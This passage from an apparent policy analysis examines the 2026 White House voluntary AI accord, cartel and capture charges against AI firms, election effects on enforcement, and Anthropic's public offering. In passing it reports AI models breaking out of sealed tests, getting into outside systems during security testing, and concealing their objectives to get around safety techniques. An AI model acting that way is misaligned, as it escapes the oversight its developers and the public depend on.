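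Companies have made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models before release, and more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. The average score was a little over 50%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public can check a voluntary promise only through what a company discloses.

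Trump called the new accord "morally binding", which is not a legal category, but its promises may still have some legal force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, as it often has with privacy policies. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord. To enforce the promises, he would have to sue a company he had been working with as a partner. California could act separately if a company wrote the promises into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and then broke them.

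### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates, but members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) give the terms. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

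These dates make the accord easier to check but not much stricter. A reporter can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but the companies may hire auditors a month before they have settled the minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Sacks had objected in September that METR could not be independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, yet nothing in the accord would stop a company from choosing an auditor with ties just as close.

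### The reasons officials gave

Trump gave growth as his main reason for not going further. On the day of the signing, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that there would be no "second place". He expected the companies to behave well, and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

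Reporters did not quote Trump on the stock market that day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, explains in the reporters' own words that data-centre investment had lifted the economy and share prices, and with them the savings and spending of richer Americans. Trump took questions for about half an hour, so he may have mentioned shares without being quoted. On this evidence, though, the accord is a much weaker example of fear of the markets than Huang's return to Nvidia, where Trump himself boasted of having stopped a collapse.

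Trump also said the country already had regulation through "the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". This claim is least convincing for the incidents that had caused the alarm. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. When a model breaks out of a test its developers thought was sealed, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended it.

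Whether the accord counts as forbearance depends on what else the president could have done. No federal law lets him license models or block their release. But in October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Some lawyers doubted that the act allowed this. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office and did not revive the reporting duty in September 2026, so he left at least one arguable power unused. He could also have asked Congress for a law, and his party controlled both chambers.

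He had already shown his lack of interest in rules nine months earlier, long before the alarm, when he signed the order against state AI laws. The task force seems to have adopted his views. According to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, its job includes preventing "overregulation", and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned for light rules.

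### The charge that the companies wanted a cartel

Many critics thought the danger in September was too much cooperation between companies and government on new rules, and that Trump was right to resist. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit sales or fix prices so that they all earn more. AI developers spend billions on each new generation of models because they fear a rival will release a better one. If they all agreed to wait a year, each could save money without losing customers to the others.

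Such an agreement could break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, even if the companies sincerely wanted safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on price competition among engineers by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. This helps explain why Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks, or at least enabled them.

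Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". If they insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Erickson's column makes the fullest case for this view:

- The audits Amodei wants would favour large companies over startups.
- Amodei's essay does not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more.
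- Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, also fund groups that call for AI regulation.
- If Congress required federal approval for large models, Anthropic would get it and startups would not. Meta's open models, which trail the best closed ones by about four months, would lose their chance to catch up.

Timothy Carney, another conservative columnist, argued that the word "capture" is too mild. He wrote that big business does not need to capture these rules because it is their "father" (Carney, 2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*). Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic could not afford to lose AI's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept soaring. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said that the companies wanted "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age (2026).

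Critics who favour regulation shared some of these suspicions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no rules were needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

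The point about startups is easy to answer because a law can exempt them from its main duties, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. In the passages Erickson quotes, Amodei asks Congress for transparency and outside audits, not a federal approval system. An approval system would protect Anthropic far more than audits would, but Erickson has to assume that Congress would later create one.

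A slowdown by the leaders alone would also work poorly as a cartel, because Meta and the Chinese developers would keep working and close the four-month gap, and the leaders would lose customers. The scheme works only if everyone has to join, and in September the two best-connected opponents of joining were Zuckerberg and Huang. The accord they shaped contains no agreement to slow down, but it commits the companies to regular meetings on safety standards. Courts usually tolerate that kind of cooperation, though the meetings would give competitors a chance to discuss how fast each is moving.

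The evidence about investors is weaker than it looks. People who fear AI may well invest in the developer they consider most careful and also donate to safety groups. Erickson links Coxon to the same donors through a 2022 scholarship, but Coxon accused his former employer of recklessness a few weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public, which seems more likely to hurt the company than help it.

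The point about liability is harder to dismiss. Audits cost a large developer little, while full liability for harm could cost it a great deal, so a company that prefers audits is at least choosing the cheaper option. Amodei could reply that liability works poorly for catastrophes, because no company can pay more in damages than it owns. That would justify adding audits to liability, but not replacing liability with audits.

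Sacks was also right that a company doesn't need an exemption to slow down on its own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But a company that pauses alone may lose business to its rivals, which is why Amodei wanted the companies to act together. His motives could easily have been mixed, but the companies that asked for legislation did not get it, so their influence can't explain why the federal government failed to regulate.

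### Elections and enforcement in other fields

The accord was signed shortly before the midterms, so the election is an obvious explanation for it. The best evidence that elections affect regulators comes from banking, where officials must often decide when to close a failing bank. Closing it hurts depositors, borrowers and staff immediately, while taxpayers usually bear the cost of delay later.

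Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç looked at elections in *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005) before they studied failing banks in weak banking systems. About a quarter of the large private banks in the 21 emerging economies they examined failed over seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or remove its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained after Brown and Dinç allowed for the economy, the banks' finances and changes of the party in power.

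Wai-Man Liu and Phong Ngo found the same pattern in the United States in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure* (2014). They studied elections for state governor, whose dates are fixed years in advance, so a banking crisis can't have caused the election. Banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before the vote. Liu and Ngo attribute the whole drop to states where the governor also had political control of the legislature. Trump had the same control over Congress in September 2026.

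Research on the SEC suggests that voters' jobs also affect enforcement. In *The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (2019), Jonas Heese found that the agency was less likely to act on accounting violations by companies with large workforces. It was more lenient still around presidential elections if the companies were in politically important states. AI developers employ few people relative to their market value, so this protection should be weak for them, though it may be stronger for companies that build data centres.

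Other studies measure political connections instead of election dates. Maria Correia's *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014) reports that companies with long records of donations and lobbying faced fewer SEC cases and lower penalties. The link was strongest for money given to politicians with power over the SEC. Connected companies may also have better lawyers or fewer violations, which could explain part of the gap. In *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020), Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao addressed this problem by using events that changed a company's link to a politician for reasons unrelated to its merger. They found that companies got more favourable merger reviews when a powerful member of a committee that oversees antitrust represented their district.

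Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). They also gave $25 million to Leading the Future. But the accord treats Brockman's company, OpenAI, exactly like Anthropic, which Trump had attacked that same month and whose chief executive had funded the other side. Donations may have bought a seat at the lunch or encouraged Trump's general goodwill towards the industry, but they did not buy OpenAI better terms.

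### Why the election could have pushed either way

A politician has reason to delay closing a bank before an election because voters would resent it, but most voters wanted more control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken the week before the Xi dinner, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. If Trump had cared only about votes, he should have announced strict rules in September and claimed the credit.

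But donors to the president's party wanted light regulation, and a fall in AI shares just before the vote would have upset people with retirement savings. A voluntary accord suited all these groups, since it let the president appear to act without imposing costs on anyone. He told reporters that it was "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". The election is therefore a plausible reason for holding a signing ceremony on the White House driveway in late September. But this explanation hasn't really been tested, because the election could also have explained strict rules or no rules.

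Trump's conduct after the vote is more informative. In Brown and Dinç's study, governments acted against failing banks once the election had passed. If Trump had been putting off tough AI rules until after 3 November, he could have proposed them once voters had given Democrats control of Congress. Instead, his task force set dates for the same voluntary promises. One month is a short time to judge by, and the task force's report is not due until about the start of February 2027, if its 120 days began on 4 October, when Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported Trump's announcement. So far, though, his conduct fits a president who never wanted binding rules better than one who was waiting for the election to pass.

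## Anthropic's public offering

The federal government acted against Anthropic months before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. In February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its models, and the Defense Department declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic was then one of the most valuable private companies in the world, so a high valuation does not always keep officials from acting against an AI firm.

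### The Pentagon dispute

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then announced his order, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

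Congress created that label for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on military systems. It allows the department to keep a company's products out of those systems, including the parts that contractors build. A designated company can therefore lose customers well beyond the government. Anthropic told investors that, however the courts ruled, the dispute might lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

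Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The department was punishing Anthropic for keeping limits on its models that the military disliked, not enforcing safety rules. The dispute does not fit the view that governments simply protect valuable AI firms, but a government can punish a company this way and still leave its consumer-protection and safety powers unused against it. Officials with enough discretion to spare a friendly firm can also punish a critical one, and the district court found that they had done so here.

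Nothing in the timing suggests that officials went easier on Anthropic because of the share sale. In February Anthropic had no public shareholders, so the loss fell on its founders, staff and private investors. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. Officials then knew that an offering might be coming, but the government kept fighting the case and won its appeal less than two months before the company's bankers set a price.

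### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, eight days before the midterm elections. It is roughly 300 pages long, with about 94 pages on risks. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had already reported some of its contents on 2 October.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its engagement with policymakers and its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It said it might face investigations, or enforcement that similar rivals would not face, and that officials might treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding its employees' visas. Anthropic did not name Trump, who had mocked its chief executive,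 Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel" in September. It said it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, especially if they sell to the government. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic's warning was more specific than most because several of the disputes had already begun. Besides the Pentagon case, Anthropic listed an FTC inquiry and the risk that Commerce Department export controls would return. It also said its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny.

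Anthropic was therefore warning investors about too much enforcement, not too little. But selective enforcement always involves some forbearance, because if officials apply a rule to Anthropic and not to a rival that has done the same thing, they are sparing the rival. The filing can't show that this has happened, since it records only what the company feared or wanted to have on record, not what any official planned.

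The rest of the risk section is about the technology. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, which supports the view that liability alone works poorly for catastrophes.

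Anthropic also warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This could benefit safety, since directors who are hard to remove can more easily hold back a profitable model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

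### What the SEC checks

SEC staff read a registration statement to see whether it tells investors what the law requires. They check that the financial statements follow accounting rules and that the description of the business matches the stated risks and figures. If something is vague or missing, they write to the company, which revises the document. They don't decide whether the shares are a good investment or whether the product is safe. Federal law forbids telling a buyer that the SEC has approved a share, and every prospectus must carry a notice that it hasn't.

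Congress chose this system in the Securities Act of 1933. Some states went further and judged the offerings themselves. In 1980 Massachusetts officials thought the share price in Apple's initial public offering was too high and stopped residents from buying. A 1996 federal law ended that power for shares listed on national exchanges.

SEC staff could have asked Anthropic to explain in more detail how a model might escape its control, but once the company had answered fully and honestly, they could not have refused the offering just because the answer was alarming. The SEC had no power over AI safety, so letting the offering proceed was not a case of holding back from using one. Other agencies could have opened cases about Anthropic's products before the sale, but none had the power to veto it on safety grounds, the way the Shanghai exchange vetoed Ant's offering on regulatory grounds.

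### New York City asks for a pause

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its plans to go public until it had resolved concerns about its governance, the safety of its technology and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The comptroller is the city's chief financial officer and advises its workers' pension funds, but he has no authority over share offerings, and Anthropic went ahead.

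The city's pension funds had yet to buy shares in Anthropic, so if the company had a serious problem, Levine had reason to want it known before the funds bought in at the offering or through an index. Theories of business influence usually assume that officials with a financial stake will want to protect a company's share price. But a stake can make an official more cautious before a sale as well as more protective after it. China's sovereign wealth fund had the opposite interest from the city's funds, because it already owned part of Alibaba when Chinese officials kept their concerns about the company quiet.

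Levine may also have wanted publicity, since AI was unpopular and the offering was the biggest financial story of the autumn. But his request still shows that a public official could question the sale openly, even if he couldn't stop it.

### Doubts about the price

In September Anthropic was considering a valuation of around $2 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that two days after the elections gave Democrats control of Congress, a sell-off wiped a record $2.3 trillion off the stock market, and some investors were weighing bids that valued Anthropic at as little as $1.1 trillion. They feared that Congress would slow the building of data centres, and some feared political retribution.

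On 10 November, Anthropic proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The sale would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia two days later, which unsettled AI shares further.

Also on 12 November, a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' leaders on the danger.

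The nonprofits will find it hard to win their case. Judges rarely stop a whole line of research, and private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must first show that the defendant's conduct cost them money or property. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue under the same law without showing such a loss. If the court dismisses the case because the nonprofits haven't shown one, it will not have decided whether the companies' conduct was lawful, and Bonta will have to explain why he did or didn't sue.

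The offering still went ahead. On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the proposed range, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. It sold 980 million shares instead of 825 million. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

An official who was afraid in early November that opening a case would ruin the sale would probably have been overestimating the risk. Investors had just faced an election result they disliked, the loss of Nvidia's chief executive and a nonprofit's lawsuit meant to shut down Anthropic's main work, yet they paid more than the company had asked. A federal case would have worried them more than the nonprofit's did, because a government has more money and more remedies.

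Anthropic may have timed its offering around changes in the government. ABC News' *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (2026), an Associated Press report, suggests that the company could be trying to sell shares before the new Democratic members of Congress take office in January, though this is the reporter's guess. The need for cash would explain the date just as well, since Anthropic had promised to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, and borrowing had become expensive. The company also wanted to list before OpenAI.

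### How much the public had at stake

Anthropic sold 980 million shares, or 5.4% of the company, at $83 each. The sale came to about $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If a regulator then opened a case and the price fell by 20%, the reported loss would be $300 billion, but people who bought in the offering would lose only about $16 billion. The rest would fall on founders, employees and earlier investors, most of whom paid far less for their shares.

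The headline value of $1.5 trillion is also inflated. At $83 a share, it implies about 18 billion shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts only 13.4 billion outstanding after the sale, which makes the company worth about $1.1 trillion. The 18 billion probably includes shares that the company could still issue for staff options, stock units and convertible notes. Using the smaller count, the offering was about 7% of the company, and a 20% fall in the share price would erase $222 billion. The new shareholders would lose $16 billion under either count.

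Their share of the risk grows quickly, because Anthropic did not adopt the usual single lock-up of about 180 days. Staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow soon after the company reports its annual results, and more after each later set of results. The banks that ran the offering also exercised their option to buy 147 million extra shares.

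| Stage | Shares the public could hold | Value at $83 | Loss from a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offering | 980 million | $81 billion | $16 billion |
| First day, with the banks' extra shares and staff shares | 1.44 billion | $120 billion | $24 billion |
| After 15 December | 1.75 billion | $145 billion | $29 billion |
| After 2 February | 2.75 billion | $229 billion | $46 billion |
| After the annual results | 4.45 billion | $370 billion | $74 billion |

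These are upper limits, since many holders will keep their shares. Still, the public's possible loss could more than quadruple within a few months even if the share price doesn't change.

Index funds will buy Anthropic shares on behalf of investors who never chose the company. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December under the fast-entry rule that SpaceX used in the summer, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Funds and other products that track the index hold more than $800 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates of about $6 billion in purchases, while Parekh's *Feeding the Geese Again* (2026) reports that JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion.

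On the lower estimate, a saver with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $75 of Anthropic stock and lose $15 if it fell by 20%. On JPMorgan's estimate, the loss would be about $30. Neither loss would make savers complain to officials. The lock-up releases matter more, because the 303 million shares that can be sold from 15 December are worth about $37 billion at the early December price, three to six times what the index funds are likely to buy.

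Early buyers have already been through a fall of this size that no regulator caused. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, closed the next day at $88.30 and were below $83 by 25 November. Anyone who bought at the opening price and sold at that point lost more than a quarter of their money.

### The delay announced after the sale

On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. The timing invites suspicion, because a company that slows down after selling shares may have kept bad news from the buyers.

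Amodei said the company would use the time to make the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, harder to steal, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. He said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company may extend the delay if the results don't satisfy it by January.

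Critics in the AI safety movement objected on grounds other than timing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several prominent researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. These critics thought a six-week delay resolved little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

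Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the suspicion that the company hid the delay from buyers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on the day of the October filing that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model, along with incidents in which four of its models got into outside systems during security tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company said the delay was to protect model weights from theft and warned that such measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. This may be the delay that Amodei announced in November or an earlier one, but either way, buyers knew that the company was willing to put off training for security.

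The pause in releases could affect revenue sooner than a delay in training, because customers pay for models they can use. If the company had decided on the pause before 18 November and not disclosed it, buyers of its shares could fairly complain. No public evidence shows that it did. Executives also have an innocent reason to stay quiet in the weeks before an offering, because securities law restricts what a company may say to promote itself outside the prospectus, and lawyers usually tell them to publish as little as possible.

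The share price doesn't support the suspicion either, because investors may have been buying for reasons other than the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above the offering price. But the shares had begun to rise on 25 November, two trading days before Amodei's essay appeared on the following Monday. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find new ways of breaking encryption, which gave traders who believed them a good reason to buy, although some experts dismissed the rumours as overblown.

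Investors had reacted differently in September, when AI shares around the world fell on the next trading day after Amodei first called for the whole industry to slow down. The two reactions are consistent if investors care less about one developer's caution than about whether all developers will buy fewer chips and sell fewer services. Officials who worry about a market fall would then have more to fear from an industry-wide rule than from a case against one company, as with California's tax revenue.

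### OpenAI's decision to wait

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in an interview published on 12 September that going public now would be "ill-advised". This pushed OpenAI's listing back to at least 2027, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. On the same day, Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, but he carried on with Anthropic's offering. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors would take the warnings seriously only if the companies gave up their offerings, their computing and their training runs, which he said is "not what they're saying".

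Primack (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing before the safety alarm began. Its timing therefore doesn't show that it put safety first and Anthropic didn't. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and he may have thought a listing would make that harder, but he may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to wait. OpenAI continued to develop and sell models in the meantime, so staying private did not slow it down.

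OpenAI is a more useful comparison for how governments behave. If officials had been protecting Anthropic's sale, they would probably have been tougher on OpenAI, which makes similar products and had similar incidents during testing but had no sale to protect. Instead, the White House accord contained the same promises for both companies, and the European Commission sent both of them questions and handled their answers at the same pace. The largest difference in treatment went against Anthropic, which alone carried the Pentagon's label while trying to sell shares.

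The comparison is flawed because Trump disliked Anthropic's politics, while OpenAI's president was one of his donors. That hostility could have offset any protection the offering gave Anthropic. Separating the two effects would require a company that was about to list and on good terms with Trump. SpaceX fits better, but its chief executive's friendship with Trump would by itself explain lenient treatment.

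### What a listing changes for regulators

Anthropic's listing may make agencies fear its shareholders as well as its lobbyists, because a case against the company could now hurt more people. Before November, such a case would have hurt investors who were mostly rich and well informed. Each release of shares now brings in buyers who may be neither, and some will hold the shares through retirement accounts.

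An agency that delayed acting on a serious problem at Anthropic would be protecting existing shareholders at the expense of later ones, as Chinese officials did with Alibaba. When a lock-up ends on a single date, an official might think the time to act is just before that date. But Anthropic's shares reach the public in batches over more than a year, so each month of delay lets more people buy without knowing about the problem.

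The FTC inquiry that Anthropic disclosed will be an early test of whether the public offering makes regulators hold back. Buyers knew about the inquiry, so investors should not be surprised if it continues. If the agency dropped it without giving a reason after the index funds had bought shares, the change in ownership would be worth examining as a possible reason, though an inquiry can also end because investigators found nothing.

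A listing also makes a company easier to watch. Anthropic must now publish its accounts every quarter and disclose important legal proceedings and risks. OpenAI has no such duty. Primack expected Anthropic to argue that this openness improves safety. The argument is partly right, because outsiders learned from one public document about a training delay, break-ins by Anthropic's models and disputes with several federal agencies, and they can compare each later filing with it. But securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to investors, so a dangerous test result that would not affect revenue might never appear.

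Legal liability strengthens the disclosure somewhat. Under the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement left out something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Losses are measured from the offering price at most, so a buyer who paid the offering price of $83 has no claim while the shares trade at $121. If an omission came to light and the price fell to $66.40, 20% below the offering price, all 1.127 billion shares from the enlarged offering could in theory support claims of almost $19 billion. In practice, companies settle for much less, as Alibaba did.

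Anthropic's early release of staff shares may weaken this protection. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue under this part of the law must show that their shares were covered by the registration statement they call misleading. Investors who bought directly from the banks can show this easily, but those who bought on the exchange may not be able to, because the seller could have been an employee whose shares were not covered. Up to 315 million employee shares could be traded from the first morning. Investors who bought on the exchange can still sue under the general law against securities fraud, but they must prove that the company knew its statements were misleading or was reckless about it.

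From about mid-December, the SEC can publish its letters to Anthropic. The letters should show whether SEC staff pressed the company for more detail on the risks of its models or asked mainly about its accounts.
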